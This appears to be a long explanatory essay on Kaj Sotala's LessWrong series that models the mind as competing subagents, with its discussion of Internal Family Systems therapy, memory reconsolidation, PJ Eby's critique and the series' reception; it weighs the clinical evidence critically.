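In some conflicts, the person goes back and forth without ever acting. To explain them, Sotala borrows the diffusion decision model from mathematical psychology. In a typical experiment, people watch dots on a screen and judge which way some of them are moving. In the model, they gather noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, and then answer. The model has four parameters: the threshold, any initial bias, the average rate at which evidence comes in, and the time needed for everything else, such as seeing the dots. When the movement is clearer, evidence comes in faster and people answer sooner. People who have just made a mistake become more cautious, which raises their threshold and slows them down.

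Choosing between an apple and a chocolate bar takes time too, although looking longer reveals nothing new. The neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy proposed in 2016 that the evidence here comes from memory, such as how each food tasted or how one felt after eating it. These memories are stored in different networks and have to pass through a narrow channel one at a time, so the considerations arrive in sequence.

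Sotala applies this to a man deciding whether to trust a friend in a risky venture. Subagent A holds that he badly needs allies, while subagent B holds that the friend seems untrustworthy and that betrayal would be terrible. An example with invented numbers shows why he may not reach a decision if both subagents contribute. A has three arguments worth +2 each, and B has three worth −3 each. The man joins if the running total reaches +5 and declines if it reaches −5. If A goes first, the total runs 2, 4, 6, and he joins before B contributes anything. If B goes first, he declines after two arguments. If they alternate, the total runs 2, −1, 1, −2, 0, −3, and he reaches no decision.

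Each side therefore has a reason to interrupt, because letting the other finish might settle the matter. Sotala thinks people experience this as intense inner conflict, with their attention pulled back and forth. The conflict eases if they can credibly commit to hearing both sides out before deciding, since neither side then loses anything by waiting. In the example, this could mean raising the threshold to 10 until both sides have made all their points. The total then ends at −3 whichever side goes first, and the man can decline on the balance of the evidence.

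Sotala had noticed that letting each part finish was an important step both in IFS and in Internal Double Crux, a technique for working through an inner disagreement. His explanation is plausible, and the diffusion model fits a wide range of laboratory choices, but experiments with dots and snacks don't show that considerations prevail by interrupting one another. Also, in Dehaene's model, rules compete to change the contents of consciousness, and each change seems to clear the evidence before the next competition, whereas the man's decision has to add up evidence over many thoughts. Sotala addresses this by proposing two levels, one that selects thoughts and one that weighs actions, although the paper he relies on doesn't mention levels.

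### Blind spots

If one process selects the thoughts that another evaluates, some evidence may never be evaluated. Yudkowsky had warned about "cached thoughts", beliefs that people acquire once and never re-examine. Sotala suspects that the problem is worse, because the mechanisms that select thoughts for re-examination also rely on old, unexamined values.

Sotala takes his example from Hazard, a LessWrong writer who was upset on a camping trip because someone had forgotten half the food. Hazard decided to stop feeling upset, the feeling disappeared, and he congratulated himself on his emotional control. He later concluded that he had only stopped listening to his emotions. Sotala argues that the relief and pride rewarded whatever had pushed the feeling out of consciousness, until the habit became automatic. After that, the absence of bad feelings looks like further proof of self-control,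 and any evidence to the contrary provokes annoyance or indifference before the person can consider it.

Like a hidden manager, such a blind spot would escape introspection, though a friend's observations or physical signs of stress might give it away.

### Trauma as a matter of degree

In *Subagents, trauma and rationality* (August 2019), Sotala places everyday procrastination on the same continuum as post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and dissociative identity disorder, in which a person seems to have several personalities. He attributes all three to memory networks that have not become integrated with each other, and says that symptoms are worse when the networks are more fragmented.

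In the mildest cases, two networks merely conflict, and noticing the discrepancy may be enough to resolve it. Ugh fields, as LessWrong writers call them, are more severe. A man who got into trouble for ignoring official letters starts to flinch at the sight of an envelope, so he leaves the next bill unpaid, gets a fine, and flinches harder next time. In still more severe cases, the painful belief is too central to push away. Sotala borrows an example from Francine Shapiro, who developed the trauma therapy EMDR. A little girl reaches for her father's hand just as his arm swings back and hits her in the face. She feels that something is wrong with her. Later rejections become linked to that memory, while her good experiences stay in a separate network, where they can't correct the feeling.

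In PTSD, ordinary things such as a motorbike or the smell of alcohol can trigger the whole memory, so protectors try to keep it out of awareness. Re-examining the memory takes calm reasoning, but the alarm it raises shuts that reasoning down, so the memory can stay unchanged long after the danger has passed.

Sotala acknowledges that clinicians and researchers disagree about whether people suppress traumatic memories, and that some experts doubt dissociative identity disorder is real. He quotes a study by Linda Meyer Williams, who interviewed 206 girls whom a hospital had treated after sexual abuse and traced 136 of them 17 years later. Of these women, 38% did not recall the abuse documented in their medical records, although only 12% said they had never been abused. The study shows that people can fail to recall even a serious event, but it does not show why. Women who had been younger at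 the time were more likely to have forgotten, as one would also expect from ordinary forgetting.

The continuum itself is a bolder claim, because symptoms can shade into each other without having the same cause. Sotala goes further and concludes that people must deal with past traumas before they can really change their minds, but one of his own examples suggests otherwise. He never learned to tie his shoelaces as a child, and out of embarrassment he wore shoes without laces well into adulthood. He eventually learned by watching a video on how to teach children to do it.

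### Changing the memory itself

Sotala thinks the mind can also revisit the painful memory that made a protector necessary, besides adding protectors. If the situation is no longer catastrophic, the protector can relax. In the comments on the akrasia post, the moderator who featured it wondered whether this "re-processing" needs language. A rabbit that nearly died in an open field may lose its fear after enough harmless visits, but it probably doesn't realise it had made a mistake.

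Sotala replied that he mostly thinks in images and bodily feelings, and that any intelligent animal needs simple models of cause and effect. He quoted a story from *Don't Shoot the Dog* about a mare learning to prick her ears for a reward. Having worked out that the reward had something to do with her ears, she turned them one at a time, flopped them sideways like a rabbit's, and finally pointed both forward. After that she knew what to do. Sotala thought this looked like more than simple reinforcement, because the mare seemed to reinterpret what had just happened.

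Another commenter pointed to memory reconsolidation, which researchers discovered in rats. Recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable, so it can change before the brain stores it again. Rats have no language, so memories can change without it. The moderator, however, had asked whether a rat also reinterprets the past, which is a separate question.

In October 2019 Sotala summarised *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* (2012), in which Bruce Ecker, Robin Ticic and Laurel Hulley explain psychotherapy through memory reconsolidation. They trace many symptoms to schemas, learned and often unspoken models of how the world works. A person may know that a schema is false and still feel that it is true, because they have not brought the two pieces of knowledge to mind together. The therapist helps the client to feel the schema vividly, find an experience that contradicts it, and hold both in mind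 together several times. One client, Richard, doubted himself at work because he expected people to hate him if he spoke with confidence, as he had hated his domineering father. Then he kept a good idea to himself in a meeting, a colleague suggested the same thing, and the others welcomed it. Recalling that scene alongside his old expectation weakened the expectation.

Lane, Ryan and colleagues (2015) made a similar case to other researchers in *Memory reconsolidation, emotional arousal, and the process of change in psychotherapy*, arguing that many kinds of therapy work by updating old emotional memories. Patihis (2015) questioned in *Let's be skeptical about reconsolidation and emotional arousal in therapy* whether emotional arousal causes improvement and whether the laboratory findings carry over to therapy. He warned that earlier attempts to use high emotion or memory distortion in treatment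 had also begun with premature optimism. In *Reconsolidation of Emotional Memories in Psychotherapy*, Lane (2023) still presents reconsolidation as a promising route to lasting change.

Laboratory results in humans have been hard to reproduce. In 2010 Daniela Schiller and colleagues taught people to fear a signal and reported that giving them a reminder shortly before they unlearned the fear kept it from coming back. A registered replication by Chalkia and colleagues in 2020 found no lasting reduction. Richard's improvement could still be real, since people can learn from a contradictory experience without erasing the old memory.

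### Meditation and the self

The later posts of *Multiagent Models of Mind* apply the model to meditation. Sotala argues that when a meditator tries to stay with the breath, other subagents compete by pushing their own concerns into consciousness. Noticing each distraction exercises the ability to label thoughts with their source, which unblending also requires. In the posts on "no-self", Sotala examines the feeling of being an "I" who watches and decides, and concludes that subsystems construct it like any other feeling. In the posts on craving, he traces much of suffering to an insistence that the present moment should feel different. These arguments rely heavily on reports from meditators, who are not neutral observers because they have trained themselves to look for the absence of a self.

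### Does Internal Family Systems work?

Sotala admitted in 2019 that IFS had little peer-reviewed research behind it. Brownstone, Hunsicker and Greene (2024), in *Internal Family Systems*, still called the evidence "strikingly small". They cited three supportive studies, together covering depression, arthritis pain, PTSD and dissociation. Yet 45,764 therapists in one online directory mentioned using the method. They also worried that encouraging people to split themselves into parts could harm those with psychosis or severe dissociation.

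Most of the newer evidence concerns PARTS, a 16-week online group programme that uses IFS to treat PTSD, with some individual counselling. *Online group-based internal family systems treatment for posttraumatic stress disorder* (2024) reports a trial of 15 people with no control group. By week 24 their symptoms had fallen by 0.9 standard deviations, and eight of the 15 had improved by a clinically meaningful amount. But people often seek help when they feel worst and then improve anyway, so some of this improvement may have happened without the programme.

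Joss, Comeau and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing comparison in *A randomized controlled trial of an online group-based internal family systems treatment*, randomly assigning 30 patients to PARTS and 30 to a nature-based stress reduction programme with the same number of sessions. The PARTS patients attended more sessions and were more satisfied. Symptoms fell significantly in both groups, with no significant difference between them. A trial this small could miss a modest advantage, but the result gives no reason to think that working with parts relieved PTSD better than the alternative. The IFS Institute celebrates the trial in *New Research Milestone* without mentioning that symptoms improved about equally in both groups. The institute's non-profit partner funded the research, although the institute says the team worked independently.

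Ally, Veltz and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic targets of Internal Family Systems*, looked at what might cause the improvement. Thirty patients enrolled in PARTS and 24 completed the study. Afterwards they reported more self-compassion and more "decentering", the ability to see thoughts as passing mental events, which is close to unblending. Patients who improved more on these measures also tended to have a larger drop in PTSD symptoms, even after the researchers adjusted for changes in self-criticism and emotional control. One would expect this from Sotala's model. But the study had no control group and measured everything at the same two points in time, so feeling better may equally have made the patients kinder to themselves.

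## The dispute over parts, the reception and the influence

PJ Eby, a long-standing LessWrong commenter who helps clients change their emotional habits, argued that even if IFS works as a therapy, its account of why it works could be wrong. He made this argument in October 2019, in a long exchange with Sotala under *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model*. He accepted that talking to "parts" can help people, especially those with severe trauma, but he distinguished a useful metaphor from an explanation.

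### Smaller agents are still agents

Eby thought that an explanation of something complicated should end in something simpler, and that Sotala's didn't. If we explain a man's wants and plans by saying that he contains several subagents that also want and plan, we still have to explain wanting and planning, now in several agents instead of one. Eby granted that each subagent might be less complex than a whole person, but each still had agency, which was what needed explaining. When Sotala described his subagents as things that try to prevent or achieve something, Eby asked what "try" meant, when they try, and how they know what to try.

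Eby also objected to calling a pattern of behaviour, such as putting off work in certain circumstances, "a procrastinating part", because this treats the pattern as a thing with its own aims. He thought this left people feeling less in control of their lives, though he acknowledged that this was an argument about values.

As evidence, Eby cited a trick for dealing with a critical inner voice. If you imagine the same words in a squeaky or seductive tone, the voice often loses its force. He argued that this would make no sense if an inner agent were determined to criticise. The argument is good against a scheming critic but weaker against Sotala's simple subagents, because a system that has merely learned to push certain words into consciousness might well fail once the words stop hurting.

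### Mental muscles

Eby proposed instead that the brain has a small number of built-in responses, which he called mental muscles. They include punishing, protesting, showing off one's virtue and defending one's ego. The responses evolved, and people learn from experience when to use them and on whom. He compared them to the circuitry that lets primates learn whether to fear snakes, which snakes to fear and how to react.

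Eby found support in *Healing the Fragmented Selves of Trauma Survivors*, a book that describes five roles parts can play: fight, flight, freeze, submit and attach. He thought that if this short list covers everybody, and other mammals behave in the same ways, the brain probably has hardware for the roles and not for the individual parts.

Suppose someone has 20 separate fears. If each fear has its own manager and firefighter, as in Sotala's robot, that person has 40 protectors. On Eby's account, five built-in responses could serve all 20 fears, with learned triggers connecting the fears to the responses. This reduces only the number of mechanisms, because the person still has to learn 20 things to be afraid of.

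Eby also argued that emotional patterns probably have no dedicated machinery, because people can erase them through memory reconsolidation but can't erase physical skills that way. This argument depends on the evidence for reconsolidation in therapy, which is still disputed.

The two accounts lead to different treatments. An IFS therapist tries to help a frightened exile feel safe and capable. Eby thought this was a mistake, because the exile is just the built-in habit of showing distress to get care, and it will never be able to do anything else. In Eby's view, the person needs to stop triggering that response and use a different one.

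He gave the example of his own stress over any serious project, which got worse when he learned to be kinder to himself. He traced this to his mother yelling at him for being too relaxed about something important, which had taught him that taking a task seriously means being stressed about it. He then imagined how she would have behaved without that belief. She would probably have told him to work on it for an hour a day before dinner and show her what he had done. He reported that his whole outlook on long-term goals changed at once. He doubted that negotiating with a "manager" based on his mother would have got him far, because any relaxed solution would have made him feel like a bad person.

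Eby compared the work to debugging. A programmer who focuses on what the code is supposed to do will struggle to see what it actually does, which may be quite stupid. Eby thought people who ask what a part wants make the same mistake, because they assume a sensible purpose and stop looking for the rule that produces the behaviour.

### Sotala's answers

Sotala replied that he had just spent several thousand words building a version of IFS without little people in it. His subagents send things into consciousness and learn from whether doing so worked. This largely answers the complaint about "trying", because for the robot's subagents the word need only mean casting votes and repeating whatever has succeeded. The complaint about the number of subagents remains, since the robot still gets new ones for new fears.

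Sotala also repeated his view that "agent" and "set of rules" can describe the same thing, such as a thermostat. Eby replied that thinking of a thermostat as wanting a certain temperature makes you worse at predicting what it will do. If someone puts a hot teapot under the sensor, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, which you wouldn't expect if you thought the thermostat wanted a warm room.

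Sotala's account can technically explain the teapot example, because an agent that knows only the sensor reading would also turn off the heating. But Eby is right that someone who hears that a thermostat "wants" the room warm will probably forget to ask what it can detect. The same could happen with a part that "wants" to keep you safe.

Sotala next argued that IFS makes predictions that an account based only on reinforcement does not. Firefighters stop pain regardless of the consequences, including damage to a person's reputation, and managers dread that loss of control, so IFS predicts that the two will fight. Sotala didn't think that knowing rewards strengthen behaviour would be enough to predict that a mind would dread losing social standing and also keep reinforcing the behaviour that causes the loss.

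Eby thought reinforcement was enough to predict this, because an immediate reward strengthens a habit more than a delayed punishment weakens it. A drinker feels better the moment he decides to drink, sometimes hours before the first glass, while the damage comes much later. Eby added that people can learn from their parents to punish themselves, and can keep doing it even though it never changes their behavior. This seems right, so the conflict alone can't show that managers and firefighters exist. Sotala said the two names are still handy for two kinds of response that anyone would have to distinguish.

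He also described his own urge to keep playing a game, which could persist after a night's sleep, when he had no pain left to distract himself from and playing would only cause more. He thought this looked like a part stuck in the "on" position. Eby answered that a game that has often relieved pain can become rewarding in itself. Neither proposed a way to test these explanations, though how the urge ends might help decide between them. If a part is stuck, the urge should fade once something switches that part off, even if the game is as much fun as ever, whereas a learned reward should bring the urge back whenever the game is within reach.

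Sotala's last defence of IFS was practical. Of the several methods he had tried, he found it had the best mix of power, flexibility and ease of learning. Coherence Therapy, the method taught in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, requires the therapist to find evidence against the client's particular belief. Sotala thought IFS had a shortcut, because he saw the same prediction beneath every extreme fear, that the feared thing would be unbearable. A person who can revisit the painful memory calmly has already contradicted that prediction, whatever the memory is about.

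Another commenter, who had talked with people at Center for Applied Rationality workshops, found that the language of parts helped people recognise their desires as their own. They often arrived thinking that some stupid force in them was resisting work. The commenter would suggest treating it as an intelligent agent and asking why it might be right, and they would realise that they hated their jobs. Eby preferred to ask people what happened when they imagined working harder. He said that sometimes the person is avoiding guilt about not having worked enough, and the job isn't the problem.

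### What each conceded

Sotala wrote a long summary of Eby's position, which Eby called excellent apart from a couple of overstatements. On 29 October Sotala turned his reply into a separate post. Eby was unhappy to be named in it and complained that it read like a rebuttal while barely disagreeing with him. Sotala apologised and said he had meant it as a compliment. Years earlier, Sotala had bought the book *Core Transformation* because Eby mentioned it, and the book had helped him through a low point and led him to other techniques.

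Eby became slightly more open to using "parts" in casual conversation, as a stepping stone that people would later discard. He also accepted that a good IFS therapist could get results. Sotala said he wasn't sure that any of his own methods required thinking in terms of parts. He mentioned a close friend who had as much IFS experience as he had and was now doing better with the approach in *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*.

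A few days later he went further. He had been watching what he actually did, and it looked more like working directly on memories. His parts had never seemed much like people, so perhaps his "IFS" had been Coherence Therapy all along. He wrote that he was "just confused about what exactly I have been doing". This candid remark weakens his case, because if an experienced user can't tell whether he has been working with parts or with memories, his success is no evidence for one over the other.

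### Parts as learned rules

Sotala set out a revised view in *My current take on Internal Family Systems "parts"* (2022). He still thought the brain contains subroutines "doing their own thing", but he described parts as clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times, according to a combination of innate and learned rules.

His example is a client in an IFS book who has a "confuser" part, which muddles her thoughts whenever they turn to something unpleasant. Sotala sees the confusion as a learned response, not the work of a sentient being in her brain that wants her confused. At some point she felt uncomfortable and happened to become confused, which pushed the discomfort out of consciousness. The relief trained a learning system to bring on the confusion again. When the therapist asks her to talk to the confuser, she retrieves the prediction that confusion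 will help. Once that prediction is in the global workspace, other subsystems can compare it with the information they hold and change the rule, although Sotala admits that he doesn't fully understand this step.

This is quite close to Eby's view, in which a learned rule triggers a response that the brain could already produce. But Sotala also suspects that the brain stores a partial "snapshot" of its state when it learned the rule. If the client first escaped into confusion at six, the snapshot may include other feelings and ways of thinking from that age, so in a sense she really is talking to a six-year-old part of herself. Treating that part like a lonely child may also help, because it brings the experience of being cared for into a memory of not being cared for.

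The snapshots are a guess, as Sotala says. One could test it by checking whether talking to a "six-year-old part" brings back facts from that age that the person couldn't otherwise recall and that a diary or parent could confirm. A childlike voice wouldn't be enough evidence, since most adults can imagine one.

The blogger David MacIver (2021) had reached a similar position in *My conception of parts work*, after a conversation with Sotala. He replaced the word "part" with "stuck modes", bundles of emotional reactions that hold together well enough to feel like a separate entity. He thought it useful to picture them as person-like, but the ideal, though probably unreachable, was to have none. When a reader asked Sotala a year after his post whether his view had changed, Sotala said he had added details but still agreed with the general picture.

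### How LessWrong received the series

Readers liked the early posts best. *Building up to an Internal Family Systems model* has 86 comments and 295 points, the forum's weighted tally of votes. The summary of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* has 341 points, while two of the 2020 posts on craving and the self have 99 and 63.

A moderator featured the IFS post because they had long wanted somebody to make a full case for IFS in terms that others could build on or falsify. According to the moderator, people on the forum and in neighbouring communities had already discussed IFS a lot, but mostly with others who knew it, and usually with a vague disclaimer that it was a "fake framework", meaning a model that people find useful without quite believing it.

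Some readers were very enthusiastic. One wanted the whole series made into a book and, as second best, nominated the IFS post for an award. Another, who had read many self-help and therapy books, thought this was the first plausible explanation of why such harmful mental habits would have evolved. A third had linked overeating to firefighters suppressing feelings such as social stress and tiredness, then stuck to a diet for 50 days and lost 2.5 kilograms. Such stories are encouraging, but people who tried the method without success had less reason to write in.

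In the forum's review of its best posts from 2019, 88 members voted on 116 posts. The 61 voters with the highest standing on the forum ranked the summary of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain* 7th, the IFS post 61st, the introduction to the series tied for about 68th, and the summary of *Consciousness and the Brain* tied for about 79th. The clear favourite of these four summarises other people's work, in which schemas matter more than subagents. Voters may simply have thought it the most useful post, so the vote doesn't settle the argument with Eby.

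*The Engines of Cognition*, the printed collection that followed the vote, includes both sides of that argument. Ben Pace's *Book Launch* (2021) lists the IFS post, the summary of *Unlocking the Emotional Brain*, and Eby's essay "The Curse of the Counterfactual" among the book's contents. One reader had also hoped that the book would include some of the exchange between the two men.

Other people on the forum didn't recognise themselves in this sort of psychology. One felt like an extreme outlier there because their mind seemed perfectly ordinary. Another replied that this was probably an illusion, because most discussion of psychological problems comes from people who have them. This is a concern for a general theory of mind, because Sotala relies heavily on introspection and therapy stories, which may over-represent people whose inner conflicts are severe enough to notice.

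### Influence beyond the series

IFS had spread through the community before Sotala wrote about it, as the moderator's note shows, so he should not be given too much credit for its popularity. *Internal family systems therapy* (2022), an InPsych article for Australian psychologists, reported that it had also become hugely popular among therapists over the previous decade. Sotala contributed a possible mechanism, which gave sceptical readers a reason to try IFS and gave critics like Eby a specific proposal to criticise.

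Sotala explained IFS through memory reconsolidation, and this mechanism appears to have lasted. Richard Ngo, who also writes about AI safety, described much the same process in a 2023 series on how fear causes inner conflict. He argues that people can resolve a conflict by finding the fears behind it and then supplying evidence that those fears won't come true, which changes the memories that caused them. His simplest example is exposure therapy for phobias. He recommends IFS for more complicated cases and links to Sotala's post on it.

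Later posts that link to it include "Towards a scale-free theory of intelligent agency" and "Emotions Make Sense", both from 2025, and "Why Control Creates Conflict, and When to Open Instead", from April 2026. These links suggest that people still consult the post, but they are weaker evidence that people accept its theory, because a link can acknowledge a large debt or just point to background reading.

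Scott Alexander has been more sceptical. He opens *Book Review: The Others Within Us* (2024) by announcing that "the demons are back". He calls IFS the "hot new psychotherapy" and says there is always one, which is supposed to cure the incurable and does well in its first few small studies.

Alexander returned to the subject in *What Is Going On In IFS?* (2024), which quotes his earlier description of a session. The therapist asks a client to look inside for whatever is sabotaging her relationship, and she finds a snake called Sabby, who has been protecting her from heartbreak since her last breakup. The client is supposed to discover Sabby and her response to a bargain, not invent them. One commenter on Sotala's IFS post had suspected that people create their parts on the spot, as improv actors create characters. If so, a therapist who expected different kinds of parts would find those instead,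 and the results would seem just as consistent.

Sotala's 2022 view can accommodate much of this. If a part is a learned rule, the rule can be real even if the client imagined the snake that represents it. But she may also have invented the story Sabby tells about the last breakup, and feeling better after hearing it won't tell her whether it was true.
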